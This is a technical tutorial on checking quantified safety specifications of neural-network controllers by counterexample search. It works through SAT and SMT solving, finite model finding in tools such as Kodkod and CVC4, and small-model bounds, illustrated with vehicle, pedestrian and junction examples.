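# Checking quantified safety specifications of learned controllers by bounded counterexample search

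## What is checked, and what a search for counterexamples does

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps observations such as sensor readings to actions such as steering or braking. Engineers build these controllers for drones, medical devices and aircraft collision avoidance. Their safety requirements usually contain the words "for all": the vehicle must keep its distance for all sensor readings, at all times, from all pedestrians. Such a requirement is called a quantified specification. No number of successful test drives can prove that it holds, because the next drive may violate it. Formal verification aims to determine mathematically whether it holds. One common method is to negate the specification, so that it describes a failure, and have a program search for a case that fits this description, called a counterexample. If the program can show that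 no counterexample exists, the specification holds.

### The controller and the loop around it

Some specifications concern the network alone. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu. Its network takes five measurements relating an aircraft to an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and returns one of five advisories: strong or weak left, strong or weak right, or "clear of conflict". One of the properties that the software's designers wrote down is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing in. With π for the network, P for the condition on its input and Q for the condition on its output, such properties have the form

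∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(π(x)).

What happens after the advisory plays no part in this. For a controller at work it does, since the controller's own actions change what it observes next. The closed loop is the controller together with the environment it acts on, each feeding the other step after step. The environment model is the set of equations or transition rules that stand for the world in a check. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, put the loop in one line, which with s for the state of the world and f for the environment model reads

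sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind speed changes, and the car's new position is its old position plus its velocity plus the wind speed. A sensor reports the new position with some error. The network takes this reading and the previous one and returns a change in velocity, which affects the next position. The car must never leave the road, provided that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. Both numbers are assumptions about the world, and the guarantee does not hold if either is wrong.

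Checking the network's outputs is only part of proving this. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug delivery, notes that tools that analyze a network in isolation cannot prove that the loop stays safe over time. Tools that analyze the network and its environment together can prove safety, but only up to a finite horizon. For the car, Daggitt and colleagues separately prove that, under the two assumptions, any controller whose outputs satisfy a certain inequality keeps the car on the road for all time. A network verifier then only has to check that the network satisfies the inequality.

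### A vehicle and its pedestrians

Take a vehicle whose controller must keep at least a distance d from every pedestrian at every time. Let x stand for everything that the environment model leaves open: where the vehicle and the pedestrians start, how the pedestrians walk, by how much each sensor reading errs. Fixing x fixes the whole run, because the controller and the environment model do the rest. Write dist(x, t, p) for the distance between the vehicle and pedestrian p at step t of that run. The specification is then

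∀x ∈ X ∀t ∈ ℕ ∀p ∈ P: dist(x, t, p) ≥ d.

The symbol ∀ is the universal quantifier and means "for all"; ∃ is the existential quantifier and means "there exists". Whether the formula is true depends on what the sets contain and what "dist" means. A structure fixes these choices. It consists of a domain, which is a non-empty set of elements for the quantifiers to range over, and a meaning for each symbol of the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* writes a structure as a pair M = ⟨d, I⟩, where d is the domain (not the distance) and I assigns the meanings. Logicians call a structure a "model" of any sentence that is true in it, but that word is best avoided here because it also means a trained network.

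The same sentence can be true in one structure and false in another. "Every y is at least 0" is true over the natural numbers and false over the integers. "If y is at least 0, then y is at least 0" is true whatever the domain and whatever "at least" means, and the Lean community's *Semantics of First Order Logic* uses a sentence like it to introduce validity. Two definitions follow, with M ⊨ φ meaning that φ is true in M:

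- φ is satisfiable if M ⊨ φ for at least one structure M.
- φ is valid if M ⊨ φ for every structure M.

A sentence is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Verification needs a slightly more general fact, also in the encyclopedia's entry. A sentence φ follows from a set of assumptions Γ exactly when no structure makes ¬φ and everything in Γ true. Here Γ consists of the arithmetic of the network and the rules of the environment model. We can therefore determine whether the vehicle must keep its distance by checking whether it can come too close while all our assumptions hold.

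### Negating the specification

Negation turns each "for all" into a "there exists". To deny that every pedestrian is far enough away is to assert that some pedestrian is too near; to deny "always" is to assert "at some time, not". A logic for the perception systems of automated vehicles, set out in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), has both equivalences among its rules. Applied to the vehicle, they give

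∃x ∈ X ∃t ∈ ℕ ∃p ∈ P: dist(x, t, p) < d.

This is a search problem, and a solution consists of particular circumstances, a step and a pedestrian. Problems of this form also suit the available tools, because satisfiability checking deals with existentially quantified formulas (Ábrahám and Kremer, 2016, *Satisfiability Checking*).

The simplest of these tools is a SAT solver. It takes a formula over variables that can only be true or false, such as ¬p ∧ (p ∨ q), and determines whether some assignment makes the formula true. Setting p = false and q = true makes this example true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so the solver avoids listing them. It assigns a value to one variable, derives the values that follow, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

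Distances and speeds are not true-or-false variables. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") accepts formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects as well. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define its task as determining whether a first-order formula is satisfiable with respect to some logical theory, such as arithmetic. De Moura and Bjørner, in an introduction with the same title, show how the parts cooperate on the formula

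¬(a ≥ 3) ∧ (a ≥ 3 ∨ a ≥ 5).

The solver first replaces "a ≥ 3" with the Boolean variable p₁ and "a ≥ 5" with p₂. A SAT solver then proposes p₁ false and p₂ true. A second component, which handles arithmetic, rejects this assignment because no number is both below 3 and at least 5. It returns a new clause, p₁ ∨ ¬p₂, which rules the assignment out. With that clause added, the SAT solver finds no satisfying assignment, so none of the infinitely many values of a satisfies the original formula.

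An SMT solver for arithmetic keeps the standard meanings of numbers and addition fixed and varies only the unknowns. A finite model finder also varies the size of the domain, trying scenes with one pedestrian, then two.

The vehicle, cut down to one step and one pedestrian who stands still, fits into a few inequalities. Let d be 2 metres. The vehicle covers 10 metres in a step unless it brakes, in which case it stops on the spot. A simple rule stands in for the network: brake if the measured gap is 12 metres or less. The true gap g is at least 2 metres to begin with, and the sensor's error e is at most 1 metre either way. Braking leaves the gap as it was, so a violation requires that the vehicle drive on:

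g ≥ 2, −1 ≤ e ≤ 1, g + e > 12, g − 10 < 2.

The values g = 11.5 and e = 1 solve this. The sensor reads 12.5 metres, so the vehicle drives on and ends up 1.5 metres from the pedestrian. If the braking threshold is raised to 13, driving on requires g + e > 13, hence g > 12, while a violation still requires g < 12. No solution exists, which proves that the controller is safe for this step, assuming the pedestrian stands still. If the pedestrian instead walks 1 metre towards the vehicle during the step, the condition for a violation becomes g − 11 < 2, and g = 12.5 and e = 1 is a solution.

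### Four things a specification quantifies over

In the small example, only g and e range over infinitely many values. The variables in a full specification range over several kinds of infinite set, and a method that works for one kind may not help with another.

**Real-valued inputs.** A sensor error can take infinitely many real values even when it is bounded, so the cases cannot be checked one by one. Computers store only finitely many numbers, but five 32-bit inputs, which a network like ACAS Xu might take, still allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations (about 10⁴⁸), too many to enumerate. Verifiers therefore have to reason about whole regions of inputs at a time, for instance by computing bounds on the network's output that hold everywhere in a box of inputs.

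**Time steps.** There is no last time step, so many tools check only up to a chosen horizon of T steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), for example, defines the avoid property of a neural feedback system (its name for a network in a closed loop) as the requirement that, for all t from 0 to T, the set of states reachable at step t contains no unsafe state. This property doesn't cover steps after T, and extending it to all time takes an argument that carries over from each step to the next. Refuting an "always" claim is easier, because any violation of a safety specification shows up in a finite run, which *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) calls a bad prefix. If the vehicle ever comes too close, it does so at some particular step, and the run up to that step is enough to show the violation. But no finite run can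 refute a requirement that the vehicle eventually reach its destination, with no deadline, since the vehicle might still arrive.

**Objects and agents.** Every street scene contains a finite number of pedestrians, but nobody can name the largest number that will ever occur. Each number gives a different system. Two pedestrians add more positions to the state than one does, so checking for two means checking a different formula with more variables. Ordinary logics for signals over time have the same difficulty. They can describe a fixed number of objects in each camera frame by giving every object its own variables, as *PerceMon* (2021) explains, but they do not allow monitors for arbitrarily many objects. The logic that *PerceMon* builds on adds a quantifier over objects for this reason. Ideally, one would prove that every possible failure already occurs with some small number of pedestrians.

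**Available actions.** The formula for the vehicle has no quantifier over actions, because the controller picks the action. Asking whether any safe action was available introduces one. Suppose the pedestrian stands 2.5 metres from the bumper and walks 1 metre towards it. Even if the vehicle brakes, the gap shrinks to 1.5 metres, and if it cannot reverse within the step, no controller could have kept a larger gap. To exclude such situations, engineers look for a set of states from which staying safe is always possible. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) requires that for every starting state in the set there exists a control signal that keeps the system in the set at all later times. Each control value comes from a box of real numbers, so there are infinitely many options at any single moment,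 and a signal specifies a value for every moment.

This condition requires that for every state there exists an action that works, so a counterexample is a state from which every action fails. A solver that finds one state and one bad action has not found a counterexample, because another action might work. Vertovec and colleagues can avoid this difficulty because the action enters their equations linearly. The best action in a box is then at one of its corners, so they can replace the "there exists" with a maximum that the verifier can compute.

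### What each outcome establishes

A counterexample refutes the specification as modelled, and anyone can check it by starting the vehicle in the stated circumstances, running the loop to the stated step, and measuring the result. The annual competition for neural network verifiers relies on this kind of check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each specification defines a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means the property is proven and "satisfiable" means it is violated. The organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it by supplying an input, which the organisers run through the network. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

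Rounding complicates replaying an input. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. But loosening a constraint can give an unsatisfiable specification a solution, so one tool could report a proof and another a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. A counterexample whose output meets the constraints only to within 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

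A search that finds no counterexample proves the specification only for the cases it covered. If the program tried all runs of up to 20 steps with up to three pedestrians and found nothing, the vehicle is safe for 20 steps among up to three pedestrians, but it could still fail at step 21. If the program ran out of time, it proved nothing. A search can cover even an infinite domain completely, as it did for the standing pedestrian. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026), an SMT solver searches for a state that violates a candidate safety certificate, and the answer "unsat" confirms the certificate for every state in the state space. Because the true dynamics are unknown, the check uses equations derived from recorded data. The solver does not verify these equations, so how well the result applies to the real machine depends on how accurate they are.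 Counterexamples can also result from an inaccurate model. If a pedestrian leaps 5 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, the counterexample refutes the specification as modelled, but it is mostly a reason to repair the environment model.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. It notes that other authors use the terms differently. Similarly, a system of logical deduction is sound if everything its rules derive is valid, and complete if its rules can derive everything valid. Gödel proved completeness for first-order logic in 1930.

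Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that searches for counterexamples by trial and error, and answers "true" whenever it finds none, is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples to find. It is not sound, because it may miss a counterexample to a false property. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but not complete. Real verifiers often start with a sound method, computing bounds that are guaranteed to contain the network's output. These bounds may be too loose to decide whether the property holds, which is why Li and colleagues' tool can return "unknown" as well as "verified" or "falsified". Akinwande and colleagues explain that state-of-the-art network verifiers recover completeness by splitting an undecided problem into smaller cases and computing tighter bounds for each, until every case is proven or one of them yields a counterexample.

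A soundness guarantee applies only to the mathematical object that the verifier analyses. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network in the vehicle rounds its results. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and the order of the operations can also change the result. They built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of the deployed version correctly.

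## How a finite model finder searches small domains

Some of the rules around a learned controller involve no arithmetic. They determine which vehicle enters a junction first, which of two disagreeing sensors takes precedence, or who may switch the system to manual control. A finite model finder is a program that checks rules like these. It looks for a small set of objects, and a way of relating them, in which all the rules hold and the specification fails. ("Model" has the logicians' meaning here, a structure.)

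### A right-of-way rule with a gap

Suppose that several vehicles reach a junction at once, and that each pair of them settles which of the two goes first. Write P(x, y) for "x goes before y". There are two rules:

- ∀x: ¬P(x, x)
- ∀x ∀y: if x ≠ y, then exactly one of P(x, y) and P(y, x) is true

So no vehicle goes before itself, and every pair has an order. The specification is that the junction never locks up, meaning that some vehicle waits for nobody: ∃x ∀y: ¬P(y, x). Its negation is

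∀x ∃y: P(y, x),

or "every vehicle waits for some vehicle". A counterexample is a structure that makes both rules and this negation true. The simplest kind of finite model finder looks for one as follows:

1. Fix a domain size n, starting with 1, and name the elements.
2. Replace each quantified formula by its instances for every element of the domain. "For all" turns into a long "and", and "there exists" into a long "or". This step is called grounding.
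3. Treat every P(a, b) as a Boolean variable and give the result to a SAT solver.
4. If the solver finds an assignment, read the relation off it. Otherwise add 1 to n and return to step 2.

With a single vehicle a, the negated specification becomes P(a, a), which the first rule forbids. With two vehicles, a has to wait for b and b for a, but the second rule allows only one of these. With three vehicles, and leaving out the cases that the first rule excludes, the negated specification becomes

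(P(b, a) ∨ P(c, a)) ∧ (P(a, b) ∨ P(c, b)) ∧ (P(a, c) ∨ P(b, c)).

Suppose the solver tries setting P(a, b) to true. Then P(b, a) is false, so a must be waiting for c, and P(c, a) is true. That makes P(a, c) false, so c must be waiting for b. This gives a cycle in which a goes before b, b before c, and c before a, so none of them can move. The search found no counterexample at sizes 1 and 2, so this one is the smallest.

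A binary relation on n elements has n² entries, each true or false, so there are 2^(n²) relations. That makes 512 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4 and about 33.5 million for n = 5. The solver rarely has to go through them all, and in the example a single guess settled every other entry. But grounding does write out every instance of every rule, and a rule with k variables has nᵏ instances. An obvious repair for the junction is a rule with three variables:

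∀x ∀y ∀z: P(x, y) ∧ P(y, z) ⇒ P(x, z).

The transitivity axiom has 27 instances for three vehicles, 64 for four and 125 for five. It rules out the cycle, since a before b and b before c now imply a before c.

With this rule, no finite number of vehicles can lock up the junction. The four-step search cannot establish this, so it tries four vehicles, then five, then six, and continues until someone stops it. A theorem prover cannot show that the formula is unsatisfiable either, because the formula has an infinite solution. If there is a vehicle for every integer and lower numbers go first, each vehicle waits for another. In practice, the user sets a limit, called the scope, on the number of elements of each kind. Beyond the scope, the specification remains unproven unless a separate proof shows that any counterexample would have to appear within the scope.

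### Translating to SAT or searching directly

The translation into Boolean logic goes back to William McCune's program MACE. The junction rules contain no functions, but other rules might use one such as "the vehicle directly ahead of x". To handle functions, a MACE-style tool introduces one constant for each element of the domain and adds constraints that the constants are pairwise distinct and that every term equals one of them. Reynolds, Tinelli and colleagues write in *Finite Model Finding in SMT* that the size of the grounded formula and the symmetry among the constants keep this approach from scaling.

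Symmetry arises because the names of the elements are arbitrary. Swapping the names b and c, for instance, turns the cycle a, b, c into the cycle a, c, b. Only 104 of the 512 binary relations on three elements differ by more than names, and only 291,968 of the 33.5 million on five elements do. Without symmetry breaking, a solver may refute the same situation up to n! times, or 120 times for five elements. Symmetry breaking adds constraints that exclude most of these copies but keep at least one representative of each case. At the junction, for example, the tool can require P(a, b), because if b goes before a instead, swapping their names gives a case that the search still covers.

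Paradox, a later MACE-style tool, breaks symmetries and reduces the number of instances by splitting rules with many variables. A rule with five variables has 100,000 instances over ten elements. If it can be split into two rules with three variables each, those two rules have 2,000 instances in total. The split requires new symbols to connect the parts.

Kodkod is the translator behind the Alloy Analyzer, which checks specifications written in Alloy. It represents each relation as a matrix of Boolean values. *Finite Model Finding*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, shows the translation on a file system with five possible elements: a root R, directories D1 and D2, and files F1 and F2. The user gives each relation a lower bound (what it must contain) and an upper bound (what it may contain). Since files cannot contain anything, ten of the 25 entries in the "contents" matrix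 are 0 from the start. The whole problem has 20 open entries, three for directories, two for files and 15 for contents. Operations on relations become operations on matrices, so the union of files and directories is an entry-by-entry "or". The rule that only directories have contents becomes a list of implications, such as "if R contains F1, then R is a directory and F1 is a file".

Kodkod also uses the bounds to find interchangeable elements. Finding every symmetry is hard, so it uses a fast greedy method. It starts with all elements in one group and splits the group only where a bound treats elements differently. For the file system, this leaves R in one group, the two directories in another, and the two files in a third. Each solution then has up to four versions that differ only in names, and the solver needs only one of them.

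In the file system example, the original rules allow a file to have two parents. The slides then add the requirement that each file and each directory have exactly one parent, which leaves no solution. The root is a directory, so it needs a parent. Since everything is reachable from the root, giving it a parent creates a loop, which another rule forbids. Kodkod returns a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of rules that contradict each other but become consistent if any one of them is removed.

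If the rules contradict each other, no structure satisfies them, so the search finds no counterexample and every specification appears to hold. This would happen if someone added to the junction rules that an ambulance goes before every vehicle, but forgot to exempt the ambulance itself. A simple precaution is to search for a structure that satisfies the rules alone.

SEM searches for models directly instead of translating the problem to SAT. It fills in the tables of functions and relations one entry at a time, backtracking from contradictions as a SAT solver does, and has built-in reasoning about equality. It also avoids much of the symmetry during the search. For example, when SEM is choosing which vehicle goes before a, and neither b nor c has come up yet, it needs to try only b, because c would lead to the same result. Neither approach handles arithmetic well, because SEM reasons only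 about equality and a SAT solver needs every number encoded in bits.

### Finite model finding inside an SMT solver

SMT solvers handle arithmetic, but they have trouble with "for all". Most of them use E-matching, which picks instances of a quantified rule by matching patterns against terms already in the problem. If the chosen instances contradict each other, the solver has a proof. If they don't, it usually returns "unknown", and the engineer cannot tell whether the specification is false or just hard to prove. Reynolds, Tinelli and their colleagues built a finite model finder into the SMT solver CVC4 to find counterexamples in such cases. *Constraint Solving for Finite Model Finding in SMT Solvers* (Reynolds, Tinelli and Barrett, 2017) gives the fullest account of it.

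The method applies to quantifiers over uninterpreted sorts, which are types such as "vehicle" whose elements the solver may choose freely. For each sort S and number k, the solver has a Boolean variable card(S, k), called a cardinality constraint, meaning that S has at most k elements. The solver works out which terms already in the problem can stand for the same element, and introduces no constants for the elements.

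One of the paper's small examples can be restated in terms of vehicles on a ring road. Let f(x) be the vehicle directly ahead of x, and suppose that a = f(b), b = f(c), a ≠ b, b ≠ c, and there are at most two vehicles. Two of the three names must then refer to the same vehicle, and the inequalities allow only a and c to do so. Merging them gives two vehicles, each directly ahead of the other. If a ≠ c were added, all three vehicles would be distinct, and no scene with at most two vehicles could satisfy the constraints.

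In general, the solver builds a graph with a node for each group of equal terms and an edge between any two groups that must differ. Assigning the terms to k domain elements amounts to coloring this graph with k colors, which is NP-complete. If every two nodes in a set of k + 1 share an edge, k elements are too few. To find such sets quickly, CVC4 divides the graph into regions so that no such set can span two of them.

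The solver first assumes that each sort has one element, and raises a sort's limit whenever that limit leads to a contradiction. With two sorts, say vehicles and lanes, the version in *Finite Model Finding in SMT* could keep adding lanes forever even though a model required a second vehicle. The 2017 version also limits the total number of elements across all sorts, and raises this total only when every way of dividing it among the sorts has failed.

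Some contradictions don't depend on the limit, so they give the solver a proof for domains of every size. Let Go(x) mean that vehicle x enters the junction, and add the rule that x enters only if it waits for nobody: Go(x) ⇒ ∀y ¬P(y, x). Two different vehicles a and b can't enter together, because then neither P(b, a) nor P(a, b) would be true, and exactly one of them must be. This argument works for any number of vehicles. A tool that grounds the rules for two vehicles, then three, then four would find no counterexample each time but would never reach the general conclusion.

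### Instantiating only what the candidate violates

Once the terms fit within the current limits, CVC4 builds a candidate structure. It copies the facts it has established into the tables for functions and relations, and fills the gaps with default values. It then checks the quantified rules against this candidate and adds only the instances that are false in it.

The junction shows how this works. Let g(x) be some vehicle that x waits for, so that the negated specification becomes ∀x: P(g(x), x). Assume that P is false by default. A run with good guesses goes like this:

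- With one vehicle, g(a) must be a. The candidate violates P(g(a), a), so the solver adds this instance. Now P(a, a) has to be true, which violates the first rule, so the solver adds ¬P(a, a). The two instances together force g(a) to differ from a, and one vehicle is not enough.
- With two vehicles, call g(a) b. P(b, a) is true and everything else is false. Nobody goes before b, so the solver adds P(g(b), b). If g(b) is b, the first rule fails for b. If g(b) is a, the second rule fails for the pair a, b. The solver adds both violated instances, and they show that g(b) is a third vehicle.
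- With three vehicles, call g(b) c. The candidate leaves a and c without an order and gives c nobody to wait for. The solver adds the two missing instances and chooses g(c) = a. Every rule now holds, and the vehicles form a cycle.

This run used seven instances. Full grounding for three vehicles produces 15 instances, with three from the first rule, nine from the second and three from the negated specification.

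Even checking a candidate could take nᵏ evaluations for a rule with k variables over n elements. In *Quantifier Instantiation Techniques for Finite Model Finding in SMT*, Reynolds, Tinelli and colleagues avoid most of these evaluations by recording which variables affected each result. In one of their examples, a rule with two variables over three elements has nine instances. For each value of one variable, the result doesn't depend on the other, so three evaluations cover all nine instances. One of the three is false, and the solver adds a single instance to represent the three that fail. They call this approach model-based instantiation. The SMT solver Z3 does something similar by running a second copy of itself to check whether the candidate satisfies a rule, and adds one violated instance at a time. In CVC4, adding one at a time was slower than adding all the representative instances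 together.

### Where it is faster and where it is slower

To test the cardinality solver by itself, Reynolds and colleagues generated 793 graph-coloring problems with 20 to 50 constants each and gave every method 60 seconds per problem. CVC4's method solved 723 problems, or 664 when the whole graph was treated as a single region. A MACE-style encoding in the same solver solved 617 and did worst on problems that needed many elements. Among the problems that only one of the two methods solved, the median size was 17 for CVC4's method and 10 for the encoding, which fits the explanation that symmetry slowed the encoding.

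The 2017 experiments on quantified formulas used problems from a verification tool at Intel, from TPTP (a standard library of problems for theorem provers), and from the proof assistant Isabelle. A solver settles a satisfiable problem by finding a counterexample and an unsatisfiable one by proving that none exists. The table shows how many problems each solver settled within the time limit, which was 600 seconds for each Intel problem and 300 seconds for each of the others.

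| Solver | Intel, satisfiable (of 149) | Intel, unsatisfiable (of 1,221) | TPTP, satisfiable (of 1,958) | TPTP, unsatisfiable (of 12,406) | Isabelle, satisfiable | Isabelle, unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 with model-based finite model finding | 149 | 1,198 | 1,277 | 3,401 | 786 | 1,736 |
| CVC4 with E-matching only | 2 | 1,217 | 30 | 6,100 | 17 | 3,858 |
| Z3 | 46 | 1,221 | 941 | 6,268 | 172 | 3,506 |

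Finite model finding is far better than ordinary SMT solving at finding counterexamples, but clearly worse and much slower at finding proofs. On one group of 488 unsatisfiable Intel problems, Z3 solved all of them in a total of 10.6 seconds, while CVC4's finite model finder solved 471 in about 5,000 seconds. The model finder tries one domain size after another, even though the contradiction doesn't depend on size. With E-matching added, it solved all 488 in 186 seconds. Reynolds and colleagues suggest trying an ordinary SMT solver first, in case it finds a quick proof, and using finite model finding if that fails. The Z3 versions in these tests date from 2012, so the results are better evidence about the two approaches than about today's solvers.

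Only a handful of the Intel counterexamples needed more than four elements of any type. This is encouraging for searches with small scopes, but the researchers had produced the problems by deleting necessary assumptions from provable ones, and faults that engineers make by accident may look different.

Paradox found the most structures on TPTP, 1,450, beating CVC4 on problems without arithmetic. CVC4 lacked some of Paradox's preprocessing, such as splitting rules. Model-based instantiation made the biggest difference on problems with many instances. Of the problems with more than 100,000 possible instances, CVC4 solved 13 when it had to generate every instance and 123 when the model-based method let it skip most of them. The largest of the 123 had more than 2.8 trillion possible instances. But the extra bookkeeping does not always help. On the Isabelle problems, CVC4 found 819 structures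 by generating every instance and 786 with the model-based method.

CVC4's successor, cvc5, still uses finite model finding as one of several techniques. *CVC5 at the SMT Competition 2024* (Aniva, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024) describes a strategy that starts from E-matching and adds a search for instances that directly contradict the current facts. cvc5 uses finite model finding for satisfiable problems and falls back on enumerating instances when the other techniques are incomplete. It handles quantifiers over numbers with separate procedures.

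### What one more element costs

Alloy users choose a scope for each check, and *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) measures the effect of choosing a larger one. The paper presents Foundry, a tool in which a language model proposes rules for coordinating parts of an application and Alloy checks them. One of the applications keeps failed messages in a "dead-letter queue", where no message may be labelled "sensitive". With one coordination rule missing, Alloy finds a counterexample with a single message and three actions: submit the message, let it fail, then label it sensitive. Cunha also wrote rules by hand for twelve designs and got only three of them right at the first attempt.

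Cunha timed the checks of the corrected versions of these twelve designs on a laptop. The scope set the maximum number of elements of each type, and a second limit set the number of time steps. With Alloy's defaults of three elements per type and ten steps, every check took less than a minute. Allowing a fourth element multiplied the time by 1.7 to 21, depending on the design, while allowing an eleventh step multiplied it by 1.1 to 2.7. The largest increase was for a course management system, whose check took 35 seconds with the defaults, 745 seconds with four elements and ten steps, and 74 seconds with three elements and eleven steps.

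Adding a vehicle creates more variables than adding a time step, which explains part of the difference. With n vehicles, a relation between two vehicles needs n² Boolean variables for each time step, so three vehicles over ten steps need 90. An eleventh step raises this to 99. Adding a fourth vehicle instead of an eleventh step raises it to 160. A larger scope also enlarges every type at once and multiplies the instances of every rule.

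One extra step adds little time, but two can add more than an extra element does. In an application for sharing evidence files, going from ten to twelve steps increased the time more than adding a fourth element did in all four designs. In one design, the extra steps raised the time from 43 to 257 seconds, while the extra element raised it to 164. These measurements were made with the model checker nuXmv, not Kodkod, so they don't show how Kodkod's own translation would scale.

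### Rules around the network, not the network itself

Finite model finding suits the symbolic layer of a system, which consists of its rules, priorities and permissions. An SMT solver can add some arithmetic to this layer as long as the quantifiers range over objects. For instance, the specification can give each vehicle x an arrival time t(x) and require that P(x, y) imply t(x) < t(y). The three-vehicle cycle would then need t(a) < t(b) < t(c) < t(a), which the solver's arithmetic part rejects without any rule about three vehicles.

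A neural network has real-valued inputs, so there is no small domain to search, and translating the network to SAT would require a Boolean circuit for every multiplication.

At the junction, the rule for Go(x) guarantees that no two vehicles enter together, however many there are, provided that each vehicle enters only when it is waiting for nobody. If a network decides when a vehicle enters, someone still has to show that the network follows this rule for every camera image it might receive, and a finite model finder cannot do that.

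## When finding no small counterexample is a proof

For some formulas, a finite search that finds no counterexample proves the specification for every size, because any large counterexample can be cut down to a small one. A class of formulas has the finite model property if every satisfiable formula in the class is true in some finite structure. For such a class, running a finite model finder alongside a complete theorem prover always gives an answer in principle, because either the finder finds a structure or the prover derives a contradiction. A small-model bound is more useful. It is a size, computed from the formula, such that a satisfiable formula is always true in some structure of at most that size, so the search can stop at that size.

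### Cutting a counterexample down

The simplest class with such a bound consists of formulas of the form

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀y₁ … ∀yₘ: φ,

where φ contains no quantifiers and no function symbols, though it may contain constants. Logicians call it the Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey class, or EPR, for "effectively propositional". According to Feldman, Padon and colleagues (2017), in *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants*, a satisfiable formula of this kind has a structure no larger than the number of its constants plus the number of its existential quantifiers. (If it has neither, one element is enough.)

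The proof starts from any structure, however large, in which the formula is true. Some choice of elements for x₁ to xₙ makes the rest of the formula, ∀y₁ … ∀yₘ: φ, true. We keep those elements and the ones that the constants name, and delete everything else. Without function symbols, the only terms in φ are variables and constants, so φ cannot refer to a deleted element. Since φ was true for every choice of y₁ to yₘ from the old domain, it is still true for every choice from the smaller one.

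Take the junction, where P(x, y) means that x goes before y, and where a vehicle enters only if it waits for nobody. The specification is that no two vehicles enter together. Its negation is

∃a ∃b: a ≠ b ∧ Go(a) ∧ Go(b),

and all the rules are universal. There are two existential variables and no constants, so the bound is 2. If a junction with 500 vehicles could violate the specification, we could delete all but two vehicles that enter together, and the rules would still hold for those two. A search that finds nothing with one vehicle and nothing with two has therefore proved the specification for any number of vehicles. Adding the transitivity rule doesn't change the bound, even though the rule has three variables, because universal variables don't count. Constants do. Suppose that the rules also name an ambulance and a fire engine, and that the specification allows at most two vehicles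 to enter at once. The negation then needs three distinct vehicles, so the bound is 2 + 3 = 5.

The deletion argument fails for the claim that some vehicle waits for nobody. Its negation is ∀x ∃y: P(y, x), and the vehicle that x waits for may be among those we deleted. We would have to keep that vehicle, then the vehicle it waits for, and so on, and with the transitivity rule this never ends.

A function symbol can cause the same problem without any existential quantifier. Let f(x) be the vehicle directly ahead of x in a queue, and let c be the vehicle at the back:

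- ∀x: f(x) ≠ c
- ∀x ∀y: f(x) = f(y) ⇒ x = y

Every vehicle x has another vehicle f(x) directly ahead of it, no two vehicles have the same vehicle directly ahead, and no vehicle is behind c. The vehicles c, f(c), f(f(c)) and so on are therefore all different, so only an infinite queue satisfies these conditions.

An alternation from ∀ to ∃ doesn't always force counterexamples to be infinite. Without transitivity, the junction had a counterexample with three vehicles. Some whole classes of formulas with alternations also have the finite model property. Elad and Shoham (2026), in *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property*, list several classical ones, including Ackermann's, which allows existential quantifiers after a single universal one.

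### Sorts, and thresholds for Alloy

The deletion argument extends to specifications with several sorts, such as robots and docks, which most specifications have. Suppose that for every robot x in a warehouse there exists a charging dock y assigned to x. Skolemization replaces y with a function, dock(x). We then keep only the elements that terms can name. If constants and outer existential variables give us three robots and one dock, the terms name three robots and 1 + 3 = 4 docks. There are no further terms, because no function maps a dock back to a robot. If we also require every dock to have a robot that guards it, each new robot leads to a new dock and each new dock to another robot, so the terms no longer give us a bound.

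*An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) gives the general test as a graph with a node for each sort. An arrow runs from sort A to sort B if some function takes an argument from A and returns an element of B, or if an "exists" over B is inside a "for all" over A. If the graph has no cycle, there are finitely many terms, and their number bounds the size of the structure.

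One sort can also contain another, as when every robot is a device. *On the Finite Model Property in Order-Sorted Logic*, by Nelson, Dougherty and colleagues, covers this case. Suppose every robot has a backup device, and the formula names r robots and d other devices. Then 2r + d devices, r of them robots, are enough: the named robots, the other named devices and one backup for each robot. If instead every device has a backup robot, each backup is itself a device and needs its own backup, so some formulas of this kind are satisfied only by infinite structures. Some tools also let a formula test whether a given device is a robot. Such formulas must be translated first, because the deletion argument doesn't hold for them.

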